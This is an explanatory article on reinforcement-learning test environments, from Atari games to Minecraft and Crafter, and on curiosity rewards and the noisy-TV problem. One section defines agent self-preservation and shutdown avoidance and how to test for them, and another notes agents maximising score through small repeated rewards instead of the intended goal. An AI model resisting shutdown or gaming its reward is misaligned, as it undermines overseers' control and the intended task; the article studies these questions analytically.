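# Open-Ended Sandboxes and Constrained Games as Tests of Reinforcement Learning Agents

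## What makes a test environment a constrained game or an open-ended sandbox

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Researchers train and test agents in simulated worlds, many of which are video games or small programs that resemble them. Some are constrained games, which have a built-in score, make only a narrow set of actions useful, and restart after failure. The Atari arcade games are the standard example. Others are open-ended sandboxes, which allow many activities and do not define success by a single built-in objective. The best known is Minecraft, where players dig, build, farm and fight as they please. The choice of world matters a good deal when studying how an agent explores without guidance and whether it acts to preserve itself.

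"Sandbox" has a second meaning in computing. Security engineers use the word for a computer cut off from real systems so that a program under test can do no harm. This meaning is unrelated to how many activities a world allows, since an experimenter can run either Minecraft or Pong on such a computer. Reinforcement learning papers mostly use the word in something like the gaming sense. *MiniHack the Planet* (2021), subtitled "A Sandbox for Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Research", presents a kit for making custom tasks out of parts of the dungeon game NetHack, and Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, calls the same kit a "sandbox framework".

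### Observation, action, reward

The agent interacts with all of these environments in the same basic loop. It receives an observation, such as a screen image, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a new observation and a numerical reward. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy, and it learns by changing the policy to get more reward. One run from start to restart is an episode. When an episode finishes, the environment sends the learning algorithm an end-of-episode signal, which means that no further reward will count.

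Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, give the usual formal version, a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each such transition. The agent tries to maximise the expected discounted return, which from time t onwards is

R(t+1) + γR(t+2) + γ²R(t+3) + …

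where the discount factor γ is usually a little below 1, so that a reward counts for less the later it arrives.

Suppose an agent starts on the leftmost square of a four-square corridor. Reaching the rightmost square gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, every other move gives 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Walking straight there takes three moves, so the return is 0.9² = 0.81. An agent that first bumps into the left-hand wall twice gets its reward on the fifth move, for a return of 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. Learning will therefore favour the straight walk, but only after the agent has reached the far end at least once. Until then every action has given zero reward, so the agent has nothing to learn from. Random moves soon reach the end of this corridor, but they would take far longer if it had four thousand squares.

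The 1 at the end of the corridor is an extrinsic reward, which the environment supplies. To encourage an agent to explore before it finds any extrinsic reward, researchers often add an intrinsic reward, which the agent computes for itself, for instance when it reaches a state unlike those it has met before. *Craftax* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) describes intrinsic reward as a signal for novelty that matters most where extrinsic rewards are rare or misleading. An agent can learn from both kinds at once, or from intrinsic reward alone.

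Observations usually show only part of the state. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), treats the policy as depending on everything the agent has seen and done, because the current observation is not enough to determine the state. So an agent that has to find its way back to a lake needs some form of memory.

### Seven separate dimensions

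"Game" and "sandbox" are two ends of a range, and an environment can be like a game in some respects and like a sandbox in others. Li and colleagues sort environments by eight attributes, including randomness and the number of agents. None of these covers who sets the goal or what happens when the agent dies, which are both hard to leave out when studying exploration and self-preservation.

Constrained games and open-ended sandboxes differ partly in who defines success. In Atari games, the makers defined it with a points counter. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) introduced software that let learning agents play hundreds of these games, and part of the games' appeal was that their makers had designed them to challenge people. Points are an imperfect guide because, as Machado and colleagues note, an agent can maximise its score in some games by repeatedly collecting small rewards while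 ignoring what a human player would call the main goal.

Minecraft has no counter of this kind. It "defines no specific reward to maximize" (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022), so the experimenter has to supply the goal. *MineDojo*, their software platform for Minecraft agents, divides tasks into programmatic ones, which the simulator can check automatically (survive a given number of days, craft a gold pickaxe), and creative ones, such as building a haunted house, which have no simple check.

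Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game modelled on Minecraft, lies between a constrained game and an open-ended sandbox. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) gives it 22 predefined achievements, such as defeating a zombie or collecting a diamond. One version of the benchmark rewards the agent for these achievements, while the other withholds that reward and uses them only to record what the agent did.

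In many environments, death ends the run. Most Atari games give the player several lives. Some researchers end the training episode when the first life is lost, while others wait until the game is over, as Machado and colleagues recommend. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) criticizes studies for using different maximum episode lengths. In Crafter, an episode ends when health reaches zero or after 10,000 steps. Hafner set no separate penalty for dying because each lost health point already reduces the reward by 0.1.

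*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of XLand, a family of three-dimensional worlds from DeepMind, in which a player hit by a tagging gadget vanishes for only three seconds before reappearing at its starting point. Every episode lasts 900 steps, or about two minutes. In NetHack, by contrast, death is permanent. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, 2020) reports that successful games last tens of thousands of turns for experts and often hundreds of thousands for others.

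Variety in layout and randomness are separate properties of a test environment. Layout is what the agent finds when an episode starts, while randomness means that the same action in the same situation can have different results. The original Atari software had neither variety in layout nor randomness, so an agent could do well by memorising a sequence of button presses. Machado and colleagues proposed "sticky actions", in which the game has a 25% chance at each step of repeating the previous action instead of taking the new one. This adds randomness but leaves the layout unchanged. In the game Asterix, it reduced the score of a program that relied on memorising from 6,909 to 308.

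Procedural generation changes the layout instead, with an algorithm building a new one for each episode. Crafter and NetHack work this way. So does most of MiniGrid, a collection of small grid puzzles with doors, keys and lava, as *Rank the Episodes* (2021) explains. Experimenters can turn this variation off by fixing the seed, the number from which the algorithm builds the layout. *AgentSpec* (2026) does this when testing agents on ten MiniGrid tasks, and allows 100 steps per episode. In Craftax, the larger successor to Crafter, even some of the rules change. The effects of the coloured potions are reshuffled every episode, so the agent must find out again which one heals.

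Lasting changes matter because they let an agent create new situations as well as find them. Hafner saw Crafter agents dig tunnel systems and build bridges and houses. In NetHack, many lasting changes are harmful. Water can rust the hero's weapons and erase the scrolls the hero carries, and the damage can affect the rest of a very long game.

Zombies and dungeon monsters follow fixed rules and count as part of the environment, but in XLand up to three players share a world, and any of them may be a learning agent. Each player has a goal the others cannot see.

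The table covers seven environments, counting Crafter and Craftax as one. Super Mario Bros., Nintendo's 1985 side-scrolling platform game, belongs close to the Atari games. The entries describe each environment's usual setup, which researchers often change.

| Environment | Who defines success | After death | Layout | Randomness | Lasting changes | Length of a run | Other agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
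| Arcade Learning Environment (Atari) | The game's score | Next life, then restart | Same start every episode | None, unless sticky actions are on | Few | Until game over or a time cap | None; opponents follow the game's code |
| Super Mario Bros. | Points, and the end of each level | Next life, then restart | Same levels every time | Almost none | Few, such as broken bricks | Minutes per level | None; scripted enemies |
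| MiniGrid | One stated goal per task | Lava ends the episode | New in most tasks, unless the seed is fixed | Low; some tasks have moving obstacles | Some, such as opened doors | Step limit, different for each task | None |
| NetHack | Score, and a final quest | Permanent; new game | New dungeon each game | High | Many, including lost equipment | Tens to hundreds of thousands of turns if successful | None; hundreds of scripted creature types |
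| Crafter and Craftax | A list of 22 or 65 achievements | Restart in a new world | New each episode | Moderate; creatures move at random | Many; agents dig and build | Up to 10,000 steps in Crafter; tens of thousands in a successful Craftax run | None; scripted creatures |
| Minecraft | The player or the experimenter | Player returns to the same world | New for each seed | Moderate to high | Almost all terrain can change | No built-in end | Optional |
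| XLand | A goal set for each task | Tagged player returns after 3 seconds | Generated; fixed within one world | Low in the physics; other players vary | Moved objects | 900 steps | Up to two others |

### Mixed cases

NetHack has features of both a constrained game and an open-ended sandbox. Like a constrained game, it has a score, a defined quest (fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and escape with it) and permanent death. But the dungeon has more than 50 generated levels, the agent has 93 possible actions, and the game contains hundreds of kinds of objects and monsters. The score is also a loose measure of success. Küttler and colleagues point out that expert players can win while keeping their score as low as possible. They still recommended comparing agents by score, because in 2020 they thought learning agents could not yet win.

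Minecraft can also serve as a constrained test. In the MineRL Diamond challenge, a research competition, agents had to obtain one diamond. Fan and colleagues treat that as a single task in a suite of 1,581 programmatic and 1,560 creative ones. The challenge leaves the world as large as ever, but only obtaining the diamond counts, so in terms of who defines success it is about as narrow as an Atari game. Much Minecraft research has been narrow in some similar way. *MineEvolve* (2026) reviews earlier work and finds that it concentrated on imitating human demonstrations, generating behaviour and following short instructions.

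So the label depends on the experiment as much as on the software. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) added scattered food and predators to Craftax and replaced the achievement rewards with a single reward that grows with the number of bodily resources (health, food, drink and energy) above half their maximum. They call the result, ForageWorld, open-ended. It meets their criteria, which are a large world, a need to combine skills, and some resemblance to nature. Matthews and colleagues use the term for worlds with generated maps, reusable skills and long-term dependencies. Neither description rules out a built-in reward. A result from an "open-ended" benchmark may therefore come from an agent that was pursuing such a reward throughout, and one has to check the reward before interpreting the agent's behavior as curious or cautious.

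### Exploration and self-preservation

Exploration is behaviour that leads an agent to states, or to facts about how the world works, that are new to it. Hafner distinguishes wide exploration, which means trying many unrelated things, from deep exploration, where each discovery depends on earlier ones. Mining a diamond in Crafter, for example, requires deep exploration. The agent needs an iron pickaxe, which requires wood, coal, iron, a table and a furnace. The furnace requires stone, and the agent needs a wooden pickaxe to mine stone.

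In an Atari game, a room the agent has found once is in the same place next time. Crafter generates a new map for each episode, so the agent can carry over a way of searching but not the locations it found. This is why Matthews and colleagues test intrinsic rewards for novelty over all of training as well as one for novelty within the current episode.

Self-preservation comes in two forms. The first is survival behaviour, which is anything an agent does that keeps it alive in the simulated world, whatever the cause. A Crafter agent that drinks from a lake and sleeps in a cave is an example. The reward can be enough to explain such behaviour. ForageWorld rewards good health directly. In early Craftax experiments, every achievement gave the same reward, and agents that entered the dungeons usually died quickly and learned to stay out. They didn't need a wish to live to learn this, because dying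 ended their rewards. Matthews and colleagues responded by raising the reward for harder achievements. Long survival may also be uninformative, since Hafner remarks that in earlier environments the player can often survive by doing nothing.

The second form is shutdown avoidance, behaviour that prevents or delays someone else switching the agent off. A test for it needs an off switch, someone who may use it, and a way for the agent to interfere. By default, the environments in the table have none of these. Death in a game is a poor substitute for shutdown because the agent keeps its learned policy in the next episode. An agent might avoid every zombie but not interfere with an off switch, or do the reverse.

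Either form counts as self-preservation only when the agent keeps it up even though it harms its assigned task or others. An agent sent for a diamond that eats on the way is only keeping itself able to do the task. If it sits in a shelter at full health until the 10,000 steps run out, it has given up the diamond to stay alive. The Craftax agents that avoided the dungeons are harder to classify. Given the reward they had at the time, they may have lost little by staying out, but they were failing to do what the designers wanted, which was to go down. With a built-in score, researchers can at least measure how much an agent lost by protecting itself, whereas in an open-ended sandbox the experimenter must first specify the task.

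## How curiosity is turned into a reward, and how noise breaks it

An agent that explores out of curiosity still learns in the ordinary way, by changing its policy to get more reward. The difference lies in the reward itself. At each step t the agent receives

r(t) = e(t) + β·i(t)

where e(t) is the extrinsic reward, i(t) is the intrinsic reward, and β is a number that sets how much the intrinsic part counts. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, describe several exploration methods in this form, with a different formula for i(t) in each. If β is too small, the agent hardly explores. If it is too large, the agent neglects its task.

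### Counting visits

The simplest intrinsic reward is a bonus for states the agent has seldom visited. If N is the number of visits so far, including the current one, the usual bonus is 1/√N. It is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. The square root comes from statistics, where the uncertainty of an estimate from N samples shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

Counting works in a corridor of four squares. It fails on video game images, because almost every screen differs from all earlier ones by at least a few pixels and so has a count of zero. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with a pseudo-count. They start from a density model, a program that assigns each screen a probability based on the screens seen so far. Let ρ be the probability of a screen just before the model learns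 from it, and ρ′ the probability just after. If the model were simply counting, ρ would equal N/n and ρ′ would equal (N+1)/(n+1), where n is the total number of screens. Solving these two equations for N gives the pseudo-count:

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If the probability of a screen rises from 0.0200 to 0.0297, the pseudo-count is about 2, as if the agent had seen the screen twice before, and the bonus is about 0.71. The probability of a familiar screen barely rises, so its pseudo-count is large and its bonus is small.

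Bellemare and colleagues tested the idea on Freeway, an Atari game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. Their agent alternated between 250,000 frames of waiting and 250,000 frames of walking. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side started near zero and then grew roughly in line with the real count, even though the cars were in different places each time. By the end, however, the pseudo-counts were only a fraction of the real counts, which were 1,285 for crossings and about 140,000 for the starting position. For training, the researchers used the bonus 0.05(N̂ + 0.01)^(-1/2), where the 0.01 prevents division by zero and caps the bonus at 0.5.

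This method uses only the screens, without the agent's actions or a model of cause and effect, so a screen can earn a bonus just for being rare. A television showing static endlessly produces rare screens, unless the density model treats all static as alike.

### Predicting the consequences of an action

In prediction-error curiosity, the agent trains a forward model, a neural network that predicts the next observation from the current observation and action. The agent's intrinsic reward is the size of the model's error. The error falls as the agent gains experience in a place, so the reward pushes it towards places it has rarely visited.

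Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, use leaves moving in a breeze to illustrate the problem with predicting every pixel. No model will predict where each leaf goes, so the error stays high and the agent keeps watching leaves that are irrelevant to anything it does. Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module is meant to filter out such things before making any prediction.

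The module has three parts. An encoder φ turns each observation, a stack of four small greyscale frames, into a list of 288 numbers called features. An inverse model takes the features of two successive observations and guesses which action the agent took between them. Training the encoder and the inverse model together favours features that help with this guess, so the encoder has no incentive to keep information about the leaves. Finally, a forward model predicts the next features from the current features and the action. The intrinsic reward is the forward model's squared error,

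i(t) = (η/2) · ‖φ̂(s(t+1)) − φ(s(t+1))‖²

where φ̂ is the prediction, φ is what the encoder actually produced, and η is a scaling factor.

Pathak and colleagues tested the filter in VizDoom, a three-dimensional world based on the shooting game Doom, by covering 40% of the agent's view with static. The agent with the full module still reached its goal every time. A version that predicted pixels did much worse, although it had managed the same task without the static. However, the agent could not influence this static. If pressing a button changes the picture, the inverse model can use that change to infer that the agent pressed the button.

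Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) point out in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that the filter's features may also leave out important parts of the world that the agent cannot immediately affect.

### Imitating a random network

An overlapping group, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, dropped the forward model. Their method uses two neural networks that both receive only the new observation. The first, the target f, starts with random parameters and never changes. The second, the predictor f̂, learns to reproduce the target's output. The intrinsic reward is the remaining error:

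i(t) = ‖f̂(s(t+1)) − f(s(t+1))‖²

The target's output means nothing in itself. The method relies on networks usually making smaller errors on inputs like those they were trained on, so a large error suggests an unfamiliar observation. In a trial with images of handwritten digits, the researchers trained the predictor mostly on zeros, plus a varying number of examples of another digit. The more examples of that digit the training data included, the smaller the predictor's error on new ones.

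The same paper lists four causes of prediction error: too little training data, randomness in what is being predicted, a model that lacks the information or capacity it needs, and a training process that fails to find the best solution. Only the first indicates novelty. Random network distillation avoids the second because its target always gives the same output for the same observation, and the third because the designers can build a predictor capable of matching the target. If a television shows 50 pictures, the predictor can learn the target's 50 outputs and the reward fades. If the pictures never repeat, the reward fades only once the predictor generalises well to all of them.

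The curiosity reward is harder to interpret than a count. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) notes that the error is a distance in an arbitrary space, and that how fast it declines with repeated visits depends on how the network happens to learn. The reward also gives little help with long-term planning. The first level of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a set of trap-filled rooms with very few rewards, has four keys and six doors. To finish the level, an agent must save two keys for the last two doors, which means leaving two easier doors shut. Burda's group found that the curiosity reward gave too little incentive to save keys, and their agents rarely did so.

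### Information gain

With information gain, the reward depends on how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs about how the world works. The agent keeps a probability distribution over θ, the parameters of its model of the world. After taking action a(t) and seeing the next state it updates this distribution, and the reward is the distance between the new beliefs and the old ones:

i(t) = KL( p(θ | history, a(t), s(t+1)) ‖ p(θ | history) )

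KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. *VIME* (Houthooft et al., 2016) used this reward with a Bayesian neural network as the world model. Such a network stores a range of plausible values for each parameter instead of a single one.

An agent thinks a button either always opens a door or opens it at random half the time, and gives each possibility a probability of 0.5. It presses the button and the door stays shut. This rules out the first possibility, so the information gain is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats (the unit of information when using natural logarithms). No model can predict what later presses will do, but the agent has nothing more to learn about the button, so its information gain is zero from then on.

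Information gain handles noise correctly in theory, but nobody can compute exact beliefs over the parameters of a large network, so in practice the reward is only as good as the approximation. *Noisy Natural Gradient as Variational Inference* (2017) reports that replacing VIME's Bayesian network with one trained by a different approximation considerably improved exploration on all three of its control tasks, with the same policy-learning algorithm. A substitute that takes less computation is to train several forward models from different random starts and reward the agent where their predictions disagree, as measured by variance. On pure noise, the models should all eventually predict the same average, so the reward should fade.

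An agent can also spend a long time on a random event before the information gain runs out, because learning the event's odds takes more observations than learning a fixed outcome. Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, built a grid world with patches of slippery ice on which the agent could not control its movement. Over 10,000 steps, their information-gain agent discovered more of the world than any other agent, but it kept going back to the ice.

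Bellemare and colleagues linked information gain to visit counts by proving that, for a broad class of density models, the information gain from seeing a state is at most 1/N̂, where N̂ is the state's pseudo-count. When the pseudo-count is 100, the gain is therefore at most 0.01, whereas the square-root bonus, 1/√N̂, is 0.1. They concluded that the square-root bonus leads to at least as much exploration, and cited an earlier proof by Kolter and Ng that bonuses shrinking as fast as 1/N can end exploration too soon to guarantee near-optimal behaviour. The 1/N̂ bound applies to models of which states occur and does not directly cover models of what actions do, such as the one in VIME.

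### Empowerment

Empowerment measures how much influence the agent's actions have over what it will observe next. The formula, as given in *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021), is

𝔈(s) = max over p(A) of I(A; S′ | s)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing the action A reduces uncertainty about the next observation S′, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing actions in state s. Someone with a remote control that can select any of 50 channels has an empowerment of ln 50, or about 3.9 nats. If the only button switches to a random different channel, the person can only choose between changing the picture and leaving it alone. Empowerment then drops to ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, because the randomness of the picture adds nothing. *Empowerment* (2013) stresses that the measure concerns only what the agent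 could do, so the agent can be rewarded for its influence without using it.

Finding the maximum takes a lot of computation. Mantiuk and colleagues calculated it one step ahead for an agent with a simple map of its grid world, but for an agent learning from images they had to assume random actions instead of searching for the best ones. Empowerment also doesn't reward novelty. An agent that already has good control where it stands has no reason to leave, and in the grid world the agent with the simple map stayed at its starting position, where it was safe from the lava.

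### The television in the maze

The trouble with noise is easiest to calculate for a general form of prediction-error curiosity in which the reward is surprisal:

i(t) = −ln p(next observation | current observation, action)

The reward is 0 for an event to which the model gave a probability of 1, and it rises as that probability falls. If a television shows one of 50 equally likely pictures at each step, a perfect model gives each picture a probability of 1/50, so the agent keeps receiving ln 50, about 3.9 nats, at every step. A visit-count bonus would fall to about 0.1 after 5,000 steps, when each picture would have appeared about 100 times, provided nothing else in view had changed.

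With a discount factor of 0.99, watching the television forever has a return of 3.9/(1 − 0.99), or about 390. Even if β is only 0.01, this adds 3.9 to the agent's total return, nearly four times as much as reaching a goal with an extrinsic reward of 1. This is called the noisy-TV problem, and it also occurs when the reward is squared error. The best single guess is then the average of the 50 pictures, and the agent is rewarded for how far each picture is from that average.

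Burda and colleagues built the television for the large-scale study, starting from a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms made with the Unity game engine. The agent could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It began in the room furthest from the goal and received a reward of 1 for reaching it. Agents with only this extrinsic reward never found the goal, but agents that also had prediction-error curiosity typically learned to reach it every time.

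The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. They tested forward models with two kinds of features, those of the Intrinsic Curiosity Module and those of a fixed random network. In both cases the agent had to predict what would happen next, so the second is different from random network distillation. The television drastically slowed learning with both kinds of features, though with enough training the agents sometimes learned to reach the goal consistently. One plausible reason is that they still received the extrinsic reward, so an agent that happened on the goal had something else to pursue. The study's curves generally average three training runs, which is enough to show that a television can seriously impair learning but not to show how often an agent recovers.

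Burda and colleagues designed this world because they "did not observe this effect" in their experiments on games, which included 48 Atari games and Super Mario Bros. Two months later, the random network distillation paper reported something very similar in Montezuma's Revenge. The experiment used sticky actions, which means the game sometimes repeated the agent's previous move. An agent rewarded for forward-model error went back and forth between two rooms because, at the boundary, it could not predict whether its next step would carry it across. Similar behaviour appeared in two other Atari games, Private Eye and Pitfall!. A little added randomness can therefore cause the noisy-TV problem in an arcade game.

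### Rewarding progress instead of error

Because prediction error on noise stays high, one option is to reward the agent for decreases in error, known as learning progress. If the model's error on an event is e(n) before it learns from a new observation and e(n+1) afterwards, the reward is e(n) − e(n+1). The idea goes back to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991, but Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that there was still no computationally feasible way to measure learning progress. Measuring it requires knowing how well an earlier version of the model would have predicted what the agent is seeing now.

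*Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity* (Kim, Sano and colleagues, 2020) introduced a reward called γ-Progress. The agent keeps a second, older copy of its forward model, and its reward is the older copy's error minus the current model's error. In *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2025), a study of a simulated zebrafish, the copy starts out identical to the current model and then follows it as a moving average. γ is set to 0.99, so each update moves the copy about 1% of the way toward the current model. This γ is not the discount factor. When the agent watches a screen of static, both models are equally wrong, so the reward is close to zero.

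Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, replace the old copy with a network that predicts errors. Their method, learning progress monitoring, works as follows:

1. The forward model predicts the next observation, and the agent records the logarithm of its mean squared error, ε.
2. A second network, the error model g, learns from a queue of recent errors how large an error the previous version of the forward model would be expected to make after this observation and action.
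3. The intrinsic reward is i(t) = g(o(t), a(t)) − ε(t).
4. After a fixed number of steps both networks learn from the latest data, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose the expected squared error for opening a door was 0.10 and the new model's error is 0.05. The reward is ln 0.10 − ln 0.05, or 0.69. If the error for watching static stays at 0.08, the reward is 0.

Hou and colleagues prove that this reward is never less than a fixed multiple of the information gain, and that it is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. They call it a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but the proof doesn't establish this, because a lower bound still allows one observation to earn a larger reward than another while teaching the agent less. The proof also assumes independent, normally distributed noise, and they acknowledge that it is hard to say what happens without that assumption. The main evidence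 for the method is therefore its experiments.

The first of these used images of handwritten digits. A 0 was always followed by the same 0, while a 1 was followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. The learning-progress reward fell to zero for both after about 150 training steps. A rival method, AMA, estimates how noisy each outcome is and subtracts that from the prediction error. It took about 400 steps, and before then it gave different rewards for the two. EDT, which rewards observations that are far from everything in the agent's memory of the current episode, kept giving higher rewards for the random digits.

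The next test was a three-room maze with 2,176 places to visit and no extrinsic reward. When one wall showed random pixels, the learning-progress agent reached an average of 1,434 places over ten runs, more than any rival. It also came first, with 1,340, when standing still replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. Without noise, EDT was slightly ahead with 1,276. The learning-progress agent reached about 1,269 places there, judging by the average that Hou and colleagues report for their method across all three versions of the maze. That is fewer than it reached with the noisy wall. Noise is unlikely to have helped, so differences of this size may be partly due to chance.

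The third world was MountainCar, a small control problem about a car in a valley. The noisy version had an extra action that froze the car and replaced the observation with random numbers. For six of the seven methods tested, the table gives the share of possible position-speed combinations that agents visited, averaged over five runs.

| Intrinsic reward | Without noise | With noise | Relative drop |
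|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Disagreement between models | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| EDT (distance from remembered states) | 82.2% | 53.5% | 34.9% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| AMA (error minus estimated noise) | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| Prediction error in inverse-model features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

The bottom row shows the Intrinsic Curiosity Module's method. Its collapse fits the weakness described earlier, since the agent controls the noise here. Learning progress lost the least, but it was well behind several other methods when there was no noise. Its lead over disagreement in the noisy version is also uncertain, because the gap is only 6 percentage points and results varied by about 15 between runs.

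Hou and colleagues also tested their method on Atari games in which a random photograph appeared when the agent did nothing. In the three games for which they give figures, the method lost less than 5% of its score. In a MiniGrid maze with lava, it did about as well as the Intrinsic Curiosity Module.

All of these environments are small or are arcade games. Kim and colleagues went somewhat further, using a three-dimensional physical environment containing other agents, some much more predictable than others. There, γ-Progress directed the agent's attention to behaviour that was complex but learnable, and it produced better world models than random network distillation or disagreement. They measured how well the agent learned to predict its surroundings, not whether it could discover tools or complete a long chain of tasks. Neither paper reports a test in an open-ended sandbox such as Minecraft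 or Crafter.

Success at ignoring a noisy television may not carry over to a sandbox like Crafter. The noise in most of Hou's tests was a picture unrelated to anything else, which an agent can safely ignore. Much of the randomness in Crafter comes from creatures, some of which can kill the agent. A learning-progress reward is also close to zero for anything the model cannot yet learn, random or not, so an agent could pass over the complicated things that make a sandbox worth exploring.

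## Why so many curiosity results come from arcade games

Much of the research on curiosity used Atari games, partly because they were convenient. They also suit curious agents unusually well, so it is hard to know how far the results apply to other environments.

### A fast and shared set of games

The Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, has a 1.19 MHz processor and 128 bytes of working memory. An emulator, a program that imitates the console, can therefore run its games much faster than real time. *The Arcade Learning Environment* reports a top speed of 6,000 frames per second, compared with 60 on the console. The speed is useful because reinforcement learning agents need a lot of experience. Machado and colleagues note that a standard training run of 200 million frames is equivalent to about 38 days of continuous play. At top speed, the emulator can run that many frames in a little over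 nine hours, not counting the time the agent needs for learning.

The software also gives every game the same interface. The agent receives a screen of 160 by 210 pixels and picks one of 18 joystick actions, and a layer of code reads the score and detects the end of the game. A researcher can run one agent on dozens of games without inventing a reward for any of them.

Curiosity researchers can also hide the score from the agent during training and use it afterwards to measure what the agent has learned. The console's tiny memory helps researchers track exploration. Bellemare and colleagues found that a single byte holds the player's current room in Montezuma's Revenge, so they could map exactly where each agent had been without giving it this information.

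The games were also attractive because researchers hadn't made them. People who build their own tests may unintentionally favour their own methods. To avoid fitting its agents to the test games, the original paper tuned them on five games and tested them on 50 others.

The suite became a standard after the success of the deep Q-network (DQN), a DeepMind program that learned to play from the screen image. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, reports that the 2013 version beat an expert human at Breakout, Enduro and Pong but fell far short at three others. A later version did better than human players in 29 of 49 games.

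From then on, anyone with a new method had published scores to beat. The 2017 thesis *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* calls using the Atari suite "crucial" for comparison with existing research. But the comparisons were often inexact. Machado and colleagues explain that rerunning older methods took so much computation that researchers compared their results with published figures, even when the experiments had followed different rules, such as those for ending an episode.

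### Montezuma's Revenge and the hard games

Many Atari games don't require curiosity. An agent can rely on epsilon-greedy exploration, which means choosing the action it currently rates best but, with a small probability ε, taking a random one. Bellemare and colleagues counted 17 games where this is not enough to reach a high score. Rewards are frequent in ten of these, such as Ms. Pac-Man, and rare in the other seven, which are Freeway, Gravitar, Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall!, Private Eye, Solaris and Venture.

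Bellemare and colleagues called this a rough taxonomy, but the games with rare rewards became the usual test set for exploration methods. *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015), an early test of prediction-error curiosity, had already chosen games in a similar way. It used 14 Atari games that had been difficult for earlier programs and that human experts still played better. Whether a game made such a list depended on the learning algorithms of the time as well as on the game.

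Montezuma's Revenge became the main showcase for curiosity methods. Its first level has 24 rooms. To leave the first room, the player must climb ladders, dodge a creature, pick up a key and go back to open one of two doors. The key is worth 100 points and the door 300, and nothing before the key earns any points. Most earlier agents averaged close to zero.

Bellemare and colleagues trained one agent with their pseudo-count bonus and one without. After 50 million frames, the agent with the bonus had visited 15 rooms and the other had visited two. The game made an attractive demonstration because this improvement was easy to see on a map. The curious agent's average score was 2,461 after 50 million frames and 3,439 after 100 million, higher than any result published by then. That was still far below the expert average of 34,900 reported in *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019).

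### Playing without seeing the score

These agents still received the game's points as well as their curiosity bonus. In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues tested how well agents could do on curiosity alone in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., a two-player version of Pong, two simulated physics tasks, and the Unity maze with and without its television. The agents received no extrinsic reward in training, except in the mazes and one small side experiment. The researchers also removed the end-of-episode signal, because an agent that receives this signal can learn to do well in some games just by staying alive.

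The intrinsic reward was prediction error. Burda and colleagues compared four things for the forward model to predict:

- the raw pixels of the next screen
- inverse-dynamics features, which come from the Intrinsic Curiosity Module's method of guessing the agent's action
- random features, the output of a fixed random network
- features from a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them

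Predicting pixels worked badly on all eight Atari games and Super Mario Bros., and the autoencoder's features were somewhat unstable, so the researchers ran only the inverse-dynamics and random features on the full set of 48 games. Agents with inverse-dynamics features scored higher than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the games, and agents with random features did so in 70%. An appendix gives figures of about 71% and 67% for most of training. Inverse-dynamics features did better than random features in 55% of the games.

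An agent can beat random play without playing well. Burda and colleagues report that in some games the curious agents' scores were comparable to those of agents trained on points. But the 75% also includes games in which the curious agent was only somewhat better than random.

In Breakout, an agent can collect points without seeing the score. The player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, which disappear and give points when hit. As bricks go missing, the pattern on the screen becomes more complicated and less familiar, so the agent's prediction error, which serves as its reward, goes up. Losing the last life brings back the complete wall, which the agent has seen many times. The agent therefore gets more reward by keeping the ball in play, which also earns points.

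In Super Mario Bros., the curious agent got through 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. This required running 2,048 copies of the game in parallel. With the usual 128 copies, the agent explored much less of the game over the same number of learning updates, though each update also drew on less experience. Burda and colleagues were careful not to claim that the agent learned efficiently.

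Some of what the agents learned also carried over to new levels. Agents trained by curiosity on Level 1-1 had a clear head start on Level 1-2, which looks similar. On Level 1-3, which has a different colour scheme, agents using inverse-dynamics features had a smaller head start, and agents using random features had none.

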